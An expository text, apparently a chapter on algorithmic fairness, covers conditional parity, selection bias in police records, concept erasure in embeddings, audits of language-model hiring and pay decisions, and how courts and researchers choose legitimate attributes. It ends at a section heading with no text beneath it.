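A discriminatory attribute may itself result from discrimination. Knox and colleagues studied this problem in police records, which include the people officers stopped but not the people they saw and left alone. In their hypothetical example, officers stop White civilians only for serious crimes but stop minority civilians regardless of what they are doing. The numbers below are invented.

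| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious crimes | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 20 | 30 |
| Other stops | 0 | 900 |
| Force used in those stops | 0 | 45 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 7.5% |
| Force per encounter | 2% | 7.5% |

Officers use force more often against minority civilians in serious cases, and use it another 45 times where they would have left a White person alone. Yet a researcher who compares people who were stopped will conclude that the police are biased against White civilians. Adding the seriousness of the crime to z would reveal the gap in serious cases. But the records contain no White civilians to compare with the other 900 minority civilians, and they don't include everything that made an officer suspicious.

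Knox and colleagues reanalysed records from New York City for 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in the decision to stop people would attribute about 10,000 handcuffings of Black and Hispanic civilians to racial bias, whereas they estimated about 56,000. Their estimate of the share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory was also higher, at 39% rather than 10%. These estimates depend on the assumed share of minority stops that would not have happened to a White person. A later *Corrigendum* concerns the values of this share used in one of the article's tables, so the exact figures need some caution.

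They also assumed that force is no more likely in a discriminatory stop than in one that would have happened anyway. Without this assumption, bias in the use of force can look larger in the records than it is. Suppose calm officers stop 10 White and 10 minority civilians and use force in 10% of their stops, while aggressive officers stop 10 White and 30 minority civilians and use force in 30%. Each kind of officer uses force at the same rate against both groups, yet the overall rate is 20% for White civilians and 25% for minority civilians. According to the note *bias both ways*, selection can distort results in either direction, and may make one type of discrimination look too large and another much too small.

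Gaebler and colleagues defend comparisons among people who have already passed through a biased stage. They consider a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. Even if the arrests were discriminatory, they happened before the prosecutor learned anyone's race, so the prosecutor's bias cannot have caused them. We can measure that bias if two conditions hold. First, the data must include both races in every stratum. Second, among arrested people in the same stratum, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to whether the prosecutor would charge the person if they perceived either race. Gaebler and colleagues call the second condition *subset ignorability*. They prove that an ordinary conditional comparison then measures a causal effect. The average effect of perceived race equals the average gap in charging rates within strata, weighted by the number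 of arrested people in each.

Subset ignorability fails if the prosecutor used information the researcher doesn't have. If, for example, witness statements are more often available in White people's cases but missing from the researcher's files, the gap will partly reflect those statements. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that studies that rely on stop or arrest records can severely underestimate discrimination.

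The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gaebler and colleagues measure the discrimination that the prosecutor adds and leave out any harm from the arrest. They admit that their approach is hard to apply when one officer both stops a person and uses force, the case Knox and colleagues studied. *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* warns that an effect among people already detained can differ greatly from more familiar causal effects, and proposes a risk ratio that needs weaker assumptions. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) defines further measures for New York and tests how sensitive its conclusions are to the assumptions behind those measures.

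The same problem can arise outside policing. If a firm promotes only exceptional women but promotes average men, women in senior posts may be treated worse than equally good men even if both groups receive bonuses at the same rate. Gaebler and colleagues observe that race has no clear moment of assignment, not even birth, because discrimination against a person's parents may have shaped that person's life. Almost any discriminatory attribute can therefore be a consequence of the protected one if we trace its causes back far enough.

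### When causal and ordinary definitions agree

Silva showed that counterfactual fairness, a causal definition, is not equivalent to demographic parity, an ordinary comparison of groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) had claimed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are basically equivalent. If they were, counterfactual fairness would be much easier to use, because comparing groups would be enough.

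If half of all women and half of all men get a high score on a test, and a school admits everyone with a high score, demographic parity holds. In one possible world, each person would have had the same score if their sex had been different, so the school is counterfactually fair. In another, everyone's score would have switched between high and low, so every decision would have changed. Both worlds produce identical data. Even an experiment that could assign sex at random would not distinguish them, because it would show each person's score for only one sex. In Silva's own counterexample, scores are normally distributed, and the unobservable quantity is the correlation between a person's two possible scores.

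The graph alone is not enough either, because sex has an arrow to the score in the second world and might also have one in the first, with an equation under which sex happens to make no difference to the score. The reverse implication, from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity, also needs conditions. Silva accepts it for models in which nothing else influences both the protected attribute and the information the predictor uses.

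Anthis and Veitch identify three situations in which a counterfactually fair prediction matches a familiar definition:

- The recorded results are wrong in a way that depends on the protected attribute. For example, race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether a person commits it. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with demographic parity.
- The true result and the protected attribute both affect who enters the data, as when sick people and wealthier people are more likely to have laboratory tests. Here it coincides with equalized odds.
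- The predictors and the protected attribute both affect who enters the data, as when a bank has records only for the people who chose to deal with it. Here it coincides with calibration, in the sense of sufficiency.

A counterfactually fair predictor uses only information that the protected attribute does not affect. In the laboratory case, selection links that information to the protected attribute only through the disease, so the link disappears among people with the same disease status.

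Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding a simulated protected attribute and each kind of bias to income records. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly recorded results | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection by true result | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection by predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

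In each row, the gap nearly vanishes only for the definition that the theory picks out. But the researchers built these biases into the data, so they knew the right graph. The theory also assumes that the protected attribute has no causes in common with the other variables, which excludes the case of the disabled drivers. It assumes that whatever the protected attribute affects carries no further information about the true result. It also assumes that causal effects never cancel exactly, which excludes the world where everyone's test score would have flipped, although an auditor cannot rule that world out from the data alone.

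## How does conditional parity work without a label to predict?

Equalized odds compares people with the same true result, such as repaying a loan. Machine learning researchers call a recorded true result a *label*, and many decisions don't have one. Conditional parity needs only an outcome, a protected attribute and, optionally, a discriminatory attribute.

Ritov and colleagues illustrate demographic parity with a school lottery. Suppose 120 children from poor families and 80 from richer families apply for 100 places. No later event will show which children should have got in, so there is no label to predict. The lottery gives every child a 50% chance, so getting a place is independent of family income without conditioning on any z.

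However, z can become necessary again if schools admit only local children. Suppose 20 poor and 80 richer children in a second neighbourhood apply for 100 places, so everyone gets in. Across the city, 80 of 140 poor children (57%) and 120 of 160 richer children (75%) now have a place. Each school treats its applicants alike, but admissions across the city satisfy parity only if neighbourhood counts as a discriminatory attribute.

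### Learned features

The outcome can also be a *feature vector*, which no person receives. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a program usually makes from each résumé or photograph before it ranks or sorts them. *Representation learning* is the search for a useful way to make these lists. Ritov and colleagues let x be the feature vector and require x ⊥ a | z, as for any other outcome.

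Further processing preserves parity, so every score or decision computed from these features alone also satisfies parity given z. An organisation can therefore prepare the features once and share them before anyone decides what to predict. Such features are hard to produce because the entire vector must have the same distribution in every group within a stratum, including how its numbers vary together.

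Ritov and colleagues describe a method for variables that are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Measure everything from its average and write

x = Ba + Cz + e.

The matrix B describes how the features change with a when z is fixed, and C describes how they change with z when a is fixed. The remainder, e, is the part of the features that a linear regression on a and z leaves unexplained. It is uncorrelated with both, and if the variables are jointly Gaussian, it is also independent of both.

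Now let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the directions in B, so that PB = B. The new features are what is left after subtracting that projection:

x′ = (I − P)x = (I − P)Cz + (I − P)e.

The term containing a is zero because (I − P)B = B − B = 0. Within a stratum, z is constant and e is unrelated to a, so x′ ⊥ a | z.

For example, suppose an employer's software computes two features from each application. Let a be the applicant's age and z their work experience, both on some convenient scale, with

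x₁ = 3a + 2z + e₁ and x₂ = 4a + z + e₂.

Age moves the features in the direction (3, 4). The direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6), and along that direction we find

0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ = z + 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂.

Age has cancelled out. Suppose two applicants both have z = 1 and no remainder, but one has a = 0 and the other has a = 1. Their original features are (2, 1) and (5, 5), and the projection sends both to (0.8, −0.6). It sends an applicant with a = 0 and z = 2 from (4, 2) to (1.6, −1.2), so the new features still distinguish levels of experience.

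The projection removes everything that lies along (3, 4), including some information about experience. If experience had moved the features in the same direction as age, the projection would have removed all of that information.

The new features can still be related to age overall, since older applicants tend to have more experience. Conditional parity allows this. Someone who wanted to remove that link too might estimate the effect of age without holding experience constant. Suppose each extra unit of age comes with one extra unit of experience on average. The features then rise by 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 1 = 5, so the direction to remove is (5, 5). What survives is proportional to

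x₁ − x₂ = z − a + e₁ − e₂.

This is independent of age overall, because z − a averages zero at every age. But among applicants with equal experience, it is lower for older ones. The second projection achieves demographic parity but breaks conditional parity, so z must be chosen before calculating B.

A yes-or-no attribute such as sex cannot be Gaussian, but the first projection still works if the remainder e has the same distribution for women and men in every stratum. This means the two groups' features can differ only by a shift.

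### Gender in word embeddings

Researchers in natural language processing were already using this idea when Ritov and colleagues wrote. A *word embedding* represents each word as a vector that a program learns from a large body of text. Arithmetic on the vectors can mirror relations between meanings. Subtracting "man" from "grandfather" and adding "woman" gives "grandmother". Ritov and colleagues report that in word2vec, an embedding trained on Google News articles, the same arithmetic turns "engineer" into "homemaker".

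In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove this bias. They took pairs of words whose meanings differ only in gender, such as "father" and "mother" or "actor" and "actress", and subtracted one vector from the other. If both words have the same z, here the rest of their meaning, the term Cz cancels and the difference mostly reflects B. The main directions among these differences, their *principal components*, form an estimated gender subspace. Projecting a word's vector onto the directions at right angles to this subspace gives its debiased vector.

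The method removed less gender information than it seemed to. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods and concluded that they mostly hid the bias. Both methods greatly reduced bias as it was then defined, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and one could recover the gender information from them.

Suppose, for example, that each person has two features. For women, these are equally often (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For men, they are equally often (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the average (0, 0), so there is no shift for a projection to remove. Because the averages are equal, a linear classifier, which adds up the features with fixed weights, learns nothing useful when we fit it to these data in the usual way. Yet the product of the two features is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so the features are not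 independent of gender. Independence would require the two groups to have the same distribution, not just the same average.

### Erasing more than the linear traces

Researchers now call this kind of removal *concept erasure*, and linear erasure can leave features far from independent of the erased attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE, a linear method that makes the groups' average vectors equal, on features that four image models had computed from photographs of faces. The tests covered 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The measure was the chance that an attacker's program scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, while attackers that used a small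 neural network averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

Newer methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still uses a projection but chooses it to make the groups' whole distributions match. The fewer dimensions the projection kept, the harder it became to recover the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains a network in repeated steps to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the features and the attribute are independent. On three text datasets, with features from a model fine-tuned for the task, classifiers detected gender or race at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method and at close to chance after Obliviator.

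The loss of accuracy depended on the model that had produced the features. In a dataset of biographies of people in 28 professions, with features from a DeepSeek model, Obliviator could erase gender with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession if it had the profession labels during erasure. The loss was larger without them. Parity can therefore be achieved without a label, but having one makes it easier to keep the features useful.

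Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a result for an ideal case. One network turns the original vector into new features, and a second tries to rebuild the original from those features and the protected attribute. If the second network rebuilds the vector perfectly and the new features are independent of the attribute, the first network has removed the attribute and nothing else. The proof assumes that the rest of the information in the vector is already independent of the attribute. Simai et al. acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't both happen otherwise, and that training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal. If a classifier fails to predict the attribute from the new features, that doesn't prove independence either, since a better classifier might succeed.

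These methods aim for independence from a without conditioning on any z, which can be the wrong target even when a method reaches it. In the example with two features, let x be the second feature and z the first. x alone gives no information about a person's sex, but x and z together determine it. He and colleagues prove more generally, for yes-or-no attributes, that if a and z are related, features that are independent of a overall and still informative about z must depend on a within at least one stratum of z. This is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to features.

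They demonstrated it with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Doctors might share features of such images so that others can detect a collapsed lung, which is z here. The attribute to hide, a, is whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. The two are strongly related, with a collapsed lung appearing in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. They compared LEACE with a version that equalises the averages within each stratum. The table uses the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before.

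| Features from the X-rays | Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 0.870 | 0.907 |
| LEACE, ignoring the diagnosis | 0.771 | 0.731 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.767 | 0.865 |

The stratified version did not hide the tube any better from the strongest attackers, but it kept far more of the information the features were meant to convey. A third method, which subtracts the overall difference between patients with and without a tube, made the tube easier to detect within a diagnosis, raising a neural network's score by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unprocessed features. The second projection in the age example similarly left a trace of age among people with equal experience. In the face photographs, most pairs of attributes were only weakly related, and the stratified version had little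 advantage for those pairs.

### Hiring with the résumé held fixed

Independent features guarantee parity in every decision based on them. A particular decision can also satisfy parity when the features still carry traces of the protected attribute, as long as the decision doesn't depend on those traces. This may explain why a simple linear edit worked well in a study of hiring by language models.

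Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed in cues to race or sex and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple test, but interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and this bias did not show in their written reasoning.

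Karvonen and Marks then edited the numbers inside open models such as Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B. They found the directions that separated the groups in an artificial dataset and moved each candidate's position along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only cue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which deleting names would not have removed. Howard and Morehouse suggested a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory a White one.

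Audits of this kind need no label because nobody has to know which candidate would have done the job well. The applications differ only in their cues to identity, so z is everything else in them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* changed only the names and asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to invite each candidate to a phone screening.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among human employers. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

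The average gap understates how often a name changed the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is the 2.12-point gap, but the model treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, treated them differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. Still, a model could have no average gap and fail parity for particular jobs, because opposite biases can cancel out across jobs as they can across two departments.

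Another audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a sex difference in the opposite direction when the outcome was estimated salary. Five models estimated a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills. The models played either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female versions. The two audits had some models in common, including GPT-4o-mini, but they tested different decisions, so the results don't contradict each other. A system may satisfy conditional parity for interview invitations and still violate it for pay.

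The male and female versions also differed in wording, as well as in names and pronouns. Male candidates received adjectives such as "decisive" and female candidates ones such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the names, titles and pronouns, the researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés. With identical adjectives and phrases, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role and in one of the four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

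The choice of z determines which figure measures discrimination. If an employer may pay more for a candidate described as decisive, the wording belongs in z, and only the effect of the name, title and pronouns counts as discrimination. If such descriptions are themselves a product of stereotypes, the whole gap counts. The same choice applies to the short recommendations the models also wrote. These recommendations used more words for warmth and fewer for agency when describing female candidates, but most of that difference followed the adjectives the researchers had put into the résumés.

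### When the model invents the person

In those recommendations, the outcome is generated text and the protected attribute is already in the résumé, so conditional parity applies directly. What to compare is less clear when a model generates both the person and the attribute. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) prompted six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women.

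Whether this is fair depends on what the share ought to be. Zheng and colleagues list three possible benchmarks: women's share of current US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), and an equal split between women and men (50.0%). One could also hold that no particular share is required. The models produced too many women by all three benchmarks, so the choice among them affects only the size of the excess. If a model made a third of its chief executives women, that share would roughly match the first benchmark but fall well below the other two.

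Zheng and colleagues argue that population statistics cannot serve as a target until someone has justified using them. They start from the idea that models distribute the chance to appear in a role, since no invented character is a mistake by itself. They then ask whose representation counts. The workforce figure may be accurate, but it results from schooling, promotion, discrimination and much else, and an evaluator who uses it as the target is committed to reproducing that result. This makes sense for a simulation of the workforce or a historical reconstruction, but otherwise it needs a separate defence.

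For an ordinary request, they choose the people who live in the place that the prompt names. They weight every resident equally, so each group's target is its share of the population. Weighting every category equally would make the target depend on how the categories are drawn. If a list of religions counted Catholics and Protestants separately instead of as Christians, Christians would receive two shares instead of one. Finally, someone has to find population data that match the categories in the generated text.

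The weakest step is the choice of residents as the relevant group. Zheng and colleagues assume this, and accept that citizens or the intended readers could be the relevant group for a different purpose. They therefore make a stronger case that each comparator needs a defence than that 49.8% is correct.

They also measured how much the choice matters, in a benchmark of 51,840 generated stories and character descriptions. It covers six models, 12 countries or regions and six occupations, including nurse, engineer and cleaner. Half of the prompts told the model to state the character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but did not specify them. For these prompts, the researchers compared the mix of ethnicities, religions and orientations with the local population, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They left gender out of this score because the population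 data record sex, not gender.

The six models scored between 0.508 and 0.606. A model that drew its characters at random from the population would have scored about 0.03, so chance cannot explain distances this large. Scoring the same texts against equal shares for every category, instead of population shares, changed the scores for individual combinations of place, occupation and format by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. Even a perfect match with the target would not rule out stereotypes in how the texts portray each group.

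Zheng and colleagues consider conditional parity only an analogy for this problem. Conditional parity compares the outcomes of people who already belong to different groups, whereas an invented chief executive has no sex until the model writes one into the story. Sex is then the outcome, x, and there is no separate protected attribute, a, to compare it across. If we put sex in both places, the formula would require a character's sex to be independent of itself, which is possible only if every character has the same sex. The analogy concerns the choice of z. Treating the workforce figure as the standard resembles letting an employer differentiate by occupation, and neither the data nor the formula can show that either choice is legitimate.

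## Which attributes may a decision maker treat as legitimate?

Conditional parity does not specify the discriminatory attribute z, so somebody has to choose it. In the consulting firm example, the woman who complains chooses it by comparing herself with men in her own position. A legislature can forbid an attribute, a court can accept or reject one in a lawsuit, and a regulator or a panel of experts can draw up a list. A statistician also chooses z when deciding which columns of a dataset to control for, although this can look purely technical.

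### How a larger z can empty the test

A rule that uses only the attributes in z always satisfies parity given z, as in the earlier example of the employer who selected applicants by zip code. Adding an attribute to z therefore makes more rules certain to pass. Ritov and colleagues call the requirement vacuous when z contains a proxy for the protected attribute, because putting an attribute in z permits the decision maker to discriminate on it.

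Treating an attribute as legitimate can excuse discrimination, as redlining shows. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black families with the same incomes apply for mortgages. A lender refuses everyone from one district, where 900 of the Black families and 100 of the White families live, and approves everyone else. It approves 90% of the White families and 10% of the Black families. The gap is 80 percentage points if z is income, but zero if z is the district. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2019) that an analysis of historical redlining that controlled for the neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders were using the neighbourhood to discriminate.

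A long list of attributes can also make the test uninformative, even if none of them is an obvious proxy for the protected attribute. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million strata, so most people in an ordinary dataset would have nobody to be compared with. But adding an attribute can also make the test harder to pass. In the earlier example of two departments whose gaps cancelled out, the university passed with no z and failed once z was the department.

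### Omitted and included variables

Researchers usually hold attributes constant with a regression, which estimates how decisions vary with group membership among people with the same values of the control variables. The list of controls can be wrong in two ways.

*Omitted-variable bias* arises when the list leaves out something relevant. Suppose loan officers consider payment history, which is related to race but missing from the researcher's data. The regression may then show a racial gap even if the officers treat applicants with the same history alike. An omission can also hide unequal treatment if the missing attribute favours the group that the officers treat worse.

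*Included-variable bias*, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, arises when the list of legitimate attributes includes one that should not excuse a difference. Controlling for the pitch of applicants' voices, for example, would hide much of a gap between men and women. Zip codes can cause bias whether they are included or left out, because they are a proxy for race where housing is segregated but may also contain information that a decision maker has good reason to use.

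Ayres illustrated the second problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for certain promotions, and its Black employees were much less likely to have one than its White employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. Ayres observed that a regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap. The smaller gap would not have been a defence, because the case was about whether the diploma requirement itself excluded Black workers.

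The latest version of the work on omitted and included variables, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns the case into a small model. Half of the employees are Black and half have a diploma. Experience, e, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to race or diplomas. The company promotes diploma holders with probability e and promotes nobody else. Let ρ be the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. Then a share (1 + ρ)/2 of Black employees and (1 − ρ)/2 of White employees have diplomas, so the gap in promotion rates at experience e is

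e(1 + ρ)/2 − e(1 − ρ)/2 = eρ.

Since e averages one half, the average gap is ρ/2. If ρ is −0.4, for example, 30% of Black employees and 70% of White employees have diplomas, and the average gap is 20 points. The table shows the promotion rates at the middle level of experience.

| People compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Same experience | 15% | 35% |
| Same experience, with a diploma | 50% | 50% |
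| Same experience, without a diploma | 0% | 0% |

All three rows describe the same promotions. The first row is the right comparison in *Griggs* because of the Court's findings about the job, which nobody could learn from the promotion records alone.

Few real attributes are clearly legitimate or clearly illegitimate. Jung and his co-authors concede that a diploma probably predicts performance at least slightly, even among equally experienced employees. If we include it in z, the company may give it any weight, but if we leave it out, even a small, justified weight counts against the company. Ayres proposed including such attributes but capping their weight at a justifiable level, though that level is hard to determine in practice.

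### Comparing people at equal risk

*Risk-adjusted regression* allows each attribute to count only as far as it predicts the result that the decision maker may legitimately care about. Jung and colleagues applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect that the person has a weapon, so the relevant result is whether the person has one.

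The first step is to estimate each person's risk from everything on record, including race:

μ = P(a frisk would find a weapon | all recorded attributes).

Leaving a protected attribute out of a risk model can distort the estimate. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, for example, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Jung and his co-authors had to fit their model of weapon risk to people whom officers frisked, because the records do not show who else was carrying a weapon. They used stops from 2008 and 2009 to fit the model, then estimated the risk of everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011.

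The second step is to compare the groups' frisk rates at equal risk. This is conditional parity with μ as the discriminatory attribute, or x ⊥ a | μ. To summarise the comparison in one number per group, they fitted

log(odds of a frisk) = θ_a + g(μ).

The odds are the probability of a frisk divided by the probability of no frisk. The curve g describes how the odds change with risk, and θ_a is the remaining difference between group a and White pedestrians, for whom θ is zero.

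Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table shows how many times greater the odds of being frisked were for Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for White pedestrians, for each choice of z.

| Held constant | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded attributes | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
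| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything makes the gap look small because some entries on the officers' forms, such as "furtive movements", are related to race but predict weapons poorly. Controlling for risk makes the gap larger than in the raw data because the White people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. The model put their average chance of carrying a weapon at 2.7%, compared with 1.7% for the Hispanic people stopped and 1.5% for the Black people stopped. The latest version of the work repeats these averages but measures the frisk gaps in percentage points. When it leaves race out of the risk model as a check, Black and Hispanic pedestrians are still frisked substantially more often than White pedestrians at equal risk.

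A simulation shows the difference between the two kinds of control more clearly. In artificial data based on the New York records, the researchers made the chance of a frisk depend on the recorded attributes but not on race. The regression with every control correctly found almost no effect of race. At equal risk, however, the true odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, and risk-adjusted regression gave estimates close to these figures. Officers who ignore race can therefore still frisk one group more than its risk justifies if they give too much weight to irrelevant behaviour.

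The third step is to test how far missing information could change the result. In the 2019 version, Jung and his co-authors imagined an unrecorded trait that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still faced more frisks at equal risk. In the latest version, the researchers instead considered an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between the estimated and true risks. That gap is large compared with an overall risk of 1.7% and corresponds to severe omissions in a simulation.

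They also divided the city's 76 police precincts into three groups by the racial mix of the people stopped, and found similar gaps in each. But these results were less certain than the citywide one. In the precincts with the largest non-White share, an average error of 0.7 points could mean that the true gap is reversed or is about ten times as large as the estimate. *rar* (Gaebler, 2024) provides free software for the regression and the sensitivity analysis.

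This method replaces a debate about many attributes with a debate about one result. In New York, the law helps settle that debate, because officers may frisk people only for safety. Someone might still argue that frisks deter crime in dangerous areas, so the researchers also controlled for location, which risked bringing back included-variable bias. An employer who used supervisors' ratings as the result would have more trouble defending that choice, since the ratings may be biased.

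A single average can also hide opposite gaps. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black ones, but the reverse was true at high risk. Parity between these two groups fails at both low and high risk, and whether the average favours one group depends on how we weight the levels of risk. Jung and his co-authors know of no settled legal answer to this problem.

Equalized odds avoids estimating risk by comparing people with the same true outcome. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, argue that this can classify a justified policy as discriminatory. Suppose a judge detains every defendant with a 40% risk of reoffending and releases every defendant with a 10% risk. One group has 30 high-risk and 70 low-risk defendants, and the other has 60 and 40. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the judge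 detains 18 of 81 in the first group (22%) and 36 of 72 in the second (50%). The judge treats people with equal risk alike, but the error rates differ because the groups contain different mixes of risk, a difficulty known as the *problem of inframarginality*. This defence is weaker if better information was available that would have shown which high-risk defendants were safe to release.

### Proposals from computer science and law

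Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders divided the overall gap into an explainable part and an illegal part. Their explainable part is

Σ P\*(z) × [P(z | men) − P(z | women)],

where P\*(z) is the average of the men's and women's admission rates in stratum z. The illegal part is whatever remains of the overall gap.

In the second version of their university example, medicine admits 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science admits 45% of men and 35% of women. Overall, the university admits 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. P\* is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. Since 20% of the men and 80% of the women apply to medicine, the explainable part is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points. The remaining 10 points are illegal discrimination.

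The calculation uses P\* rather than each programme's actual admission rate because discrimination has already affected the actual rates. Medicine admits only 17% of its applicants because most of them are women, whom it treats worse, while computer science admits 43%. Using these rates would raise the explainable part to 15.6 points by counting some of the discrimination as explainable.

The illegal part is an average of the gaps within strata, so opposite gaps can cancel out and make it zero even when conditional parity fails. Žliobaitė and her co-authors leave the choice of explanatory attribute to the law or to experts in the field.

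Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed *conditional demographic disparity* as statistical evidence for European courts. For each stratum, it compares the disadvantaged group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted:

P(woman | rejected, z) − P(woman | accepted, z).

For a yes-or-no decision, this difference is zero exactly when conditional parity holds, because independence is symmetric. In the same university example, women make up 82% of the applicants medicine rejects and 71% of those it admits, a difference of 11 points. In computer science, the difference is 6.5 points, even though the gap in admission rates is 10 points in both programmes. The measure thus depends on the mix of applicants as well as on how the programme treats them. It is meant to give judges a common starting point while leaving them to decide which attributes to condition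 on and how large a disparity is unlawful.

Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, compare a model's errors instead of its decisions. Let π be a person's true probability of defaulting on a loan, π̂ the model's estimate, and ε = π̂ − π the error. *Conditional estimation parity* requires that

E[ε | a, z] = E[ε | z].

Conditional estimation parity requires the average error to be the same for every protected group among people with the same legitimate attributes. Suppose two groups have the same incomes and debts, but their true risks are 10% and 15%. A model that estimates 12% for everybody treats the groups alike but overestimates the first group's risk by 2 points and underestimates the second's by 3. A model that estimates 10% and 15% violates conditional parity for its estimates but satisfies conditional estimation parity.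 If people with the same legitimate attributes had the same true risk in every group, the two requirements would be the same for average estimates.

Sargeant and Magnusson make this proposal because UK law often accepts true differences between people, whereas the modeller is, in their view, responsible for estimation errors. They count an attribute as legitimate if it would belong in a true model of the result. Zip codes are legitimate in flood insurance, where they stand in for terrain and past flooding, but not in university admissions. The modeller makes this judgement first, and a court may review it.

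They apply their approach to a Finnish case in which a bank refused someone credit for online purchases. To score the applicant, the bank used attributes such as first language, age and place of residence to work out how common bad credit records were in the applicant's groups, but it did not ask about income. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found discrimination, prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine.

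Nobody can observe the true probability π, so conditional estimation parity is hard to check, as Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge. An attribute can also belong in the true model without being legitimate to use. Sex can help predict insurance claims, but insurers could use it only until 2012, because the European Court of Justice overturned the rule that had allowed it. UK law still allows financial firms to price risk by age. In these cases, lawmakers and judges decided which true differences a firm could use.

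### Which comparison each legal doctrine needs

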